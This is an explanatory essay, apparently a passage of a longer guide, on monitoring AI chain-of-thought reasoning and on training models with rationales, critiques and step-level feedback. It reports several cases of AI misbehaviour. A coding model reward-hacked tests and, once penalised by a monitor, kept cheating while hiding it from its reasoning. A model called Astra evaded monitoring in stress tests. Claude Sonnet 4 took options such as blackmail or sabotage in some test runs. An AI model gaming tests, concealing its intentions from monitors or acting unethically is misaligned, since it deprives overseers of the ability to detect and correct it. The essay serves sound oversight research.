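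For many purposes, a supervisor only needs the reasoning to be monitorable, meaning it contains enough information for a reader to detect the behaviour she is worried about. METR had a second model read the first model's reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. The second model caught 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those where it wasn't. Even at that accuracy, if only 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others, so only about one flag in five would be right.

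These results suggest that written reasoning exposes complicated plans better than it exposes simple biases. A model can mark down start-ups without writing that it is doing so. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that even when a task is complicated enough to need written reasoning, monitoring that reasoning isn't guaranteed to work.

### What developers reported in 2026

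Monitorability can also fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information, and it sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so.

OpenAI adds that its concern rests largely on those tests, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. However, Astra's system card, as quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Some AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were more worried about the precedent set by Astra's design, which other companies might develop into models whose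 reasoning nobody can read.

Supervisors can't easily compare developers on how faithfully their models' stated reasons reflect the real ones. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report them systematically in its safety framework reports. A supervisor should therefore test the model she uses, and test it again whenever the developer replaces it.

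### Checks a supervisor can run

The most direct check is to change the factor the expert cited and see whether the verdict changes. The supervisor should also change a factor the expert didn't cite. In the earlier example, turning a failed credential test into a pass lowers the reviewer's probability by an average of 10 points, while replacing the start-up with an established company lowers it by 30.

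If the verdict stays the same after the cited factor is removed, the stated reason may still be real. When a system has two serious faults, either may be enough for the reviewer to call it unsafe, so the supervisor would have to remove both to change the verdict. If removing the cited factor does change the verdict, that factor matters, but others may matter too.

This check is easiest with a model, which can judge each version in a separate conversation. Its answers may vary by chance, so one run of each version isn't enough. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% "unsafe" verdicts to 60% would require about 29 runs of each. A human reviewer would recognise the file, so the organisers should give her the altered version much later, or spread the changes across different cases as in the regression.

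The supervisor can also test whether the reasons help readers predict the expert's verdicts. She shows some readers the expert's past verdicts with reasons and others the same verdicts without them, then asks both groups to predict the expert's verdicts on new cases. If the first group does no better, either the reasons contain little information about how the expert judges or the readers failed to use it. Better predictions are useful in themselves, but they don't prove that the reasons are faithful. If nearly every start-up in the new cases fails the credential test, "it failed the test" will predict the reviewer's verdicts almost as well as her distrust of start-ups. The new cases should include start-ups that pass and established companies that fail.

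It's also easy to ask a model the same question many times and compare its reasons. If it always answers "unsafe" but cites a different fault each time, probably none of those faults is decisive by itself, though it may be responding to several together. A variation is to ask whether system A is safer than system B, then whether B is safer than A. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that support the same answer to contradictory questions with different lines of reasoning. If a model says yes both times and gives a sensible argument each time, it probably constructed at least one of those arguments to fit its answer.

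A model can give the same false reason every time, so consistency is weaker evidence that a stated reason is real than inconsistency is that it isn't. The people who chose the stockings on the right would probably have kept denying that position mattered, however often anyone asked.

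## Training a model on reasons instead of labels

A reason is useful for training a model only if it improves the model's answers on cases that nobody has explained, however convincing it is. In one artificial task, a model learned more from 5,000 examples with explanations than from 50,000 without them, but on three ordinary language datasets the same method made no measurable difference.

### How much information one example carries

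A bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers, so a yes-or-no label carries at most one. It carries less if the model can already guess the answer. When a model is 90% sure of each label, and rightly so, a label gives it only 0.47 bits on average. Other kinds of feedback have higher limits:

| Feedback on one example | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
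| A yes-or-no label | 2 | 1 bit |
| The first wrong step in a ten-step solution, or "none" | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Eight marked sentences in a 32-sentence film review | 10.5 million | 23 bits |

Much of this information may be useless. Any reader could have predicted some of the marked sentences, and others reflect one annotator's habits.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critique-GRPO* that feedback showing where an error is can greatly reduce how much a learner has to search. Suppose a solution has five steps with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible solutions. A learner who hears only "right" or "wrong" may have to try them all. If she also hears which step went wrong first, she needs at most 16 attempts, because each failure rules out one of the three wrong options at a known step. If she hears the correction as well, she needs at most six. Models don't start from blind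 guesses and critics make mistakes, so the advantage is much smaller in practice.

### Marked phrases in film reviews

The annotator rationales that Zaidan and colleagues collected are a simple way to direct a model to the relevant parts of a text. Their classifier gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. It is trained to classify each film review correctly, and to do so with more confidence for the full review than for a copy without a phrase the annotator marked.

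If x stands for the words in a positive review, v for those in the shortened copy and w for the weights, the extra requirement is w·x − w·v ≥ μ, where μ is a margin that the researchers choose. The left side is the total weight of the deleted words, so marking "the romance was enchanting" pushes the program to count those words towards a positive verdict. With only a label, the program would have to infer which of the review's many words mattered. The program can break the requirement at a penalty, so one badly chosen phrase has a limited effect.

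Marking phrases roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four annotators the researchers timed. The last column of the next table uses that rate to show how many plain labels would take the same total time.

| Reviews | Reviews with marked phrases | Accuracy | Time, in plain labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 0 | 86.9% | 800 |
| 800 | 400 | 89.2% | 1,200 |
| 800 | 800 | 89.3% | 1,600 |
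| 1,600 | 0 | 88.5% | 1,600 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 91.7% | 2,400 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 92.2% | 3,200 |

In the time it takes to label 1,600 reviews, an annotator could label 800 and mark phrases in all of them, which gave slightly higher accuracy. Marking phrases in only half of the 800 gave almost the same accuracy in three-quarters of the time. But the test set contained only 200 reviews, so these differences amount to one or two reviews, and Zaidan and colleagues did not show that the differences were significant. The fourth annotator took 4.5 times as long when she marked phrases, so she could have labelled 3,600 reviews in the time she would need to label and mark 800.

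The case for marking phrases is stronger when examples are scarce. Marking phrases added 3.7 points when all 1,600 reviews were already labelled. A safety team with a few hundred past incidents has no others to label, but it can mark the lines in each log that revealed the fault.

Later work qualifies the result. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, replaced the deleted-phrase method with a model of how an annotator picks phrases, and used her choices as evidence about the correct weights. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that phrases picked by a program helped just as much as phrases picked by people, so at least some of the benefit doesn't require anyone's time. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, measured a neural network's accuracy at 90.0% with human rationales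 and 88.5% without, a difference of three reviews between the best runs of each version.

### When a reason applies to other cases

In *Giving Reasons* (1995), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that a reason is broader than the decision it supports, so giving one commits the giver to other cases. A reviewer who calls a system unsafe because it failed the credential test should say the same of the next system that fails it, or explain the difference. This breadth makes a reason useful for training, because a model that learns how much weight to give the word "enchanting" in one review can apply that weight to other reviews containing the word.

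In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) tested when a model can use that breadth. They built an artificial task in which each example was a row of 20 numbers. The first number was a code and the second was a switch, and together they determined which numbers to count. With code 962 and switch 1, the answer was "yes" if the row contained more 80s than 40s. With the same code and switch 2, the model had to compare 17s and 27s instead. The explanation for a row listed its code and the four numbers that might matter. To classify a new row, the system looked up explanations written for earlier rows and gave them to RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

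With 5,000 training examples, accuracy was below 65% without explanations and above 98% with them. With 50,000 unexplained examples, it reached only 87%. An organisation in this position would do better to pay for explanations than for more labels if each explanation costs less than nine times as much as a label. It might need far fewer than 5,000 explanations, since ten examples shared each code and so could share an explanation.

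The explanations helped much less when each one covered fewer cases. In one version, every explanation belonged to a single row and the test rows had new codes. Looking up explanations then raised accuracy by 7.6 points if similar codes had similar explanations, and by 4.3 points if the pairing was random. The system also had to identify which explanation applied. Removing the code from the rows cut accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%.

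Hase and Bansal derive six conditions from these experiments. The explanation has to help the model infer something it can't easily get from the example itself. It also has to be relevant to other cases. A new case needs some easily recognised feature that leads the model to the right explanation, and the model must be able to interpret the explanation it finds. The part that classifies and the part that looks things up must each work reasonably well before the other starts to train.

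At least one of these conditions seems to fail on ordinary data. In nine comparisons on three datasets of English sentences, Hase and Bansal found that looking up explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On one dataset, doubling the number of examples from 5,000 to 10,000 raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

The explanations suggest some causes. One annotator had to say whether a sentence about a baby and a guitar implies that the baby is blonde, and explained the answer with "Not all babies are blonde." That implies very little about other sentences, and the model had probably learned it already. Explanations in the other two datasets were closer to rules, such as that the words "'s husband" between two names indicate a marriage. But they were few, with 203 for 7,016 training examples in one dataset and 169 for 68,124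 in the other.

When a relevant pattern and an irrelevant one always occurred together in training, explanations also failed to make RoBERTa rely on the relevant one. For example, if every start-up in the training cases failed the credential test, writing "failed the credential test" beside each case might not stop a model from learning to distrust start-ups. RoBERTa is much worse at following written instructions than current models, so this failure may be less common now.

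### Judging each step

A solution to a mathematics problem can reach the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out. Outcome supervision rewards it anyway, while process supervision judges the steps. The usual procedure is:

1. A model writes a solution as a series of separate steps.
2. A person marks each step as right or wrong, often stopping at the first mistake.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these marks.
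4. The reward model scores new solutions, either to choose the best of several or to train the first model.

One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the probabilities that its steps are right. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%, so a long solution scores well only if every step is very likely to be right.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared judging only a model's final answers with judging its reasoning steps, using school-level word problems. Judging only the answers led to about the same final accuracy with less annotation. But to get correct reasoning as well, they needed either judgements of the steps or a reward model that imitated them. Their best results cut the share of right answers that had faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

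On harder problems, judging the steps also improved the answers. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 judgements of steps in 75,000 solutions. They then used reward models to choose among many attempts at each test problem. The model trained on steps chose a right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on outcomes. The two had different training sets, which could account for some of the difference, but smaller experiments with matched data also favoured steps. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but step labels also show where the first one is.

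Neither result controls for annotation effort. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem with almost no human effort, whereas people need a long time to judge 800,000 steps. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model lists step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for reasons that include how hard it is to tell whether an intermediate step is correct and how models tend to exploit the reward model's errors. R1 learned mainly from automatic checks of its final answers. No program can check the verdict of a safety review, so outcome labels lose their advantage in annotation effort there.

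### Written critiques

A critique can show which step is wrong, why, and what to do instead. Zhang and colleagues used critiques to improve GRPO, a common training method. In GRPO, a model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. One model that had stopped improving under this kind of training still failed 29% of its training problems on all four attempts.

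The researchers gave the model its failed attempts with different comments and asked it to try again. When told only that the solution was incorrect, it solved 7% of these problems. Adding the correct answer to the comment made no difference. With a step-by-step critique, it solved 55%, even though only about 60% of the critiques were valid.

Their training method, Critique-GRPO, builds this second attempt into the process:

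1. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a score of 1 or 0.
2. If every attempt fails, the model reads a critique of each and writes a revised solution.
3. The system scores the revisions and selects some of them, preferring correct ones.
4. The model trains on both the first attempts and the selected revisions. Training gives extra weight to parts of a correct revision that the model would have been unlikely to write by itself.

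The next table shows average accuracy across eight question sets for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, after training on 4,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o wrote the step-by-step critiques.

| Feedback in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Scores only (best version) | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Scores, and "this is incorrect" before a second attempt | 44.6% | 66.0% |
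| Scores, and the correct answer before a second attempt | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Scores, and a step-by-step critique before a second attempt | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Critiques beat scores alone by about four points on both models. The comment "this is incorrect" accounts for more than 40% of that advantage, although it gives no information beyond the score. That part must come from the second attempt and the changes to the training procedure. The reasons themselves add a little over two points.

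In a separate analysis that introduced the changes one at a time, language feedback added 0.6 points and the extra weight on unlikely but correct text added 3.1. These figures depend on the order of the changes, and without the revisions there would be nothing to apply the extra weight to. The average is also sensitive to small test sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, nine more correct answers in one 40-question competition account for 2.8 of the 4.4 points.

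Qwen3-8B reached 68.1% when it wrote its own critiques, so the critic did not have to be a stronger model. How the model used the critiques mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only to imitate written critiques, it scored 34.8%, barely better than with no further training. Hase and Bansal cite a similar pattern in earlier work, in which models learned to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task.

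Critiques can also improve the model that does the scoring. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), Ankner, Paul and colleagues had a reward model write a critique of an answer before scoring it. This made it better than ordinary reward models at picking the preferred answer from a pair, by 4.7 points for a smaller model and 5.8 for a larger one. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (2024) instead added reasons to existing pairs, explaining why one answer was better. A machine wrote these reasons, just as the film reviews were marked automatically, and models trained with them needed fewer pairs to learn the preference.

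### Examples of good conduct and the reasons for it

Reasons might matter more when the training cases can't cover every situation a model will face. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that used tests set in fictional jobs. Each test gives a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, took an unethical option of this kind in 22% of runs.

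The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI did not take the unethical option. They then made a second version of this dataset by instructing the AI that wrote the responses to think carefully about ethics and transparency, and they removed this instruction before training. The AI behaved acceptably in both versions, but in the second it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice.

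| Training data | Approximate size, in tokens | Unethical behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, acceptable actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more scenarios | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last row is the most interesting, because the training conversations hardly resemble the tests. Training the model on advice to other people improved its own behaviour, as if the reasons had committed it to other cases in Schauer's sense. This model also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on acceptable actions in scenarios similar to the tests lowered the test scores without improving the model's behaviour in general.

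This is weaker evidence for reasons than the title suggests, because the reasoning was not the only thing that changed. The extra instruction could have improved the responses in other ways. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, the rate of unethical behaviour was 19%, even though the unrevised responses presumably contained reasons too, so the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. A cleaner experiment would train a second model on the best responses with the reasoning deleted and the actions kept. Anthropic also ran all the tests itself, on its own models.

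### Annotators who disagree

Training on labels usually means choosing one label per example, often the majority's. If 60 people out of 100 say that one sentence implies another and 40 say it doesn't, the majority label leaves out the disagreement. Collecting 100 labels for every example would be expensive, so Beiduo Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing the Big through the Small*, asked whether a few explanations could replace them.

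Researchers took sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled and asked language models to estimate how those people had split. The estimates were closer to the real split when the models were also given explanations for the pairs from a handful of annotators. An explanation can show that a sentence has a second reasonable reading, which may help a model judge how many other people would read it that way.

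The estimates were less dependable as training data. When Chen and colleagues trained smaller models on them, sets that matched the human split about equally well led to noticeably different results. The method also predicts what people would say, which isn't always what is true. It suits questions such as whether a reply is offensive, where the spread of opinion is part of the answer. But if four safety reviewers disagree because only one found a fault, the supervisor needs to know about the fault, and a forecast of how 100 reviewers would vote could hide it.

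### What happens when training rewards the reasons

A model rewarded for its reasons can learn to write whatever the judge likes. The film reviews give a mild example. Strout and colleagues took reviews that both networks had classified correctly and asked people which network had highlighted sentences that better supported its classification. People preferred the network trained on human rationales for 43% of these reviews and the other network for 20%, and rated the two equal on the rest. On reviews that both networks got wrong, the network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the mistake, while the other more often highlighted sentences that supported the right answer. There were few such cases, but in them the other network's explanations would have been more useful to a supervisor trying to catch errors, even though people had liked that network's explanations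 less.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a more serious version at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks had learned to cheat, for example by making the tests pass without writing a working program. It often stated this plan in its written reasoning, where a weaker model monitoring it could spot the plan. The researchers then penalized the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, so the monitor missed much of what it had previously caught.

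Process supervision also rewards written reasoning, so it could carry the same danger. It is probably safest where someone can check each step and the task can't be done without the steps. A model can satisfy a judge who objects to stated intentions just by leaving them out, but it has to produce valid lines to satisfy one who checks a calculation line by line. Similarly, in METR's experiments with clues, models could rarely hide steps that they needed to write down to solve the problem.

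Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even though this means giving up some improvement in behaviour. If the raw reasoning is unsuitable for users, the developer can hide it and show a summary. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from several AI companies, asked developers to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning and to consider this when choosing training methods. In the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic turned off the model's private reasoning in the datasets of dilemmas and advice, so the training shaped the explanations that users see without directly rewarding the private reasoning that a monitor might read.

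That separation may not be complete. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) found that training only on a model's final output can still make its reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to make its output look safe may do the same in its reasoning. And if safe-looking reasoning tends to come before safe-looking output, rewarding the output also rewards the reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, so developers can't assume this source of evidence will remain useful.

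An organisation that trains a model on reasons can check for this problem using one monitor and some cases kept out of the training. The model's actions alone should show whether it cheated in those cases. If the model cheats as often after training as before, but the monitor finds fewer admissions of cheating in its reasoning, then training has changed only what the model writes.
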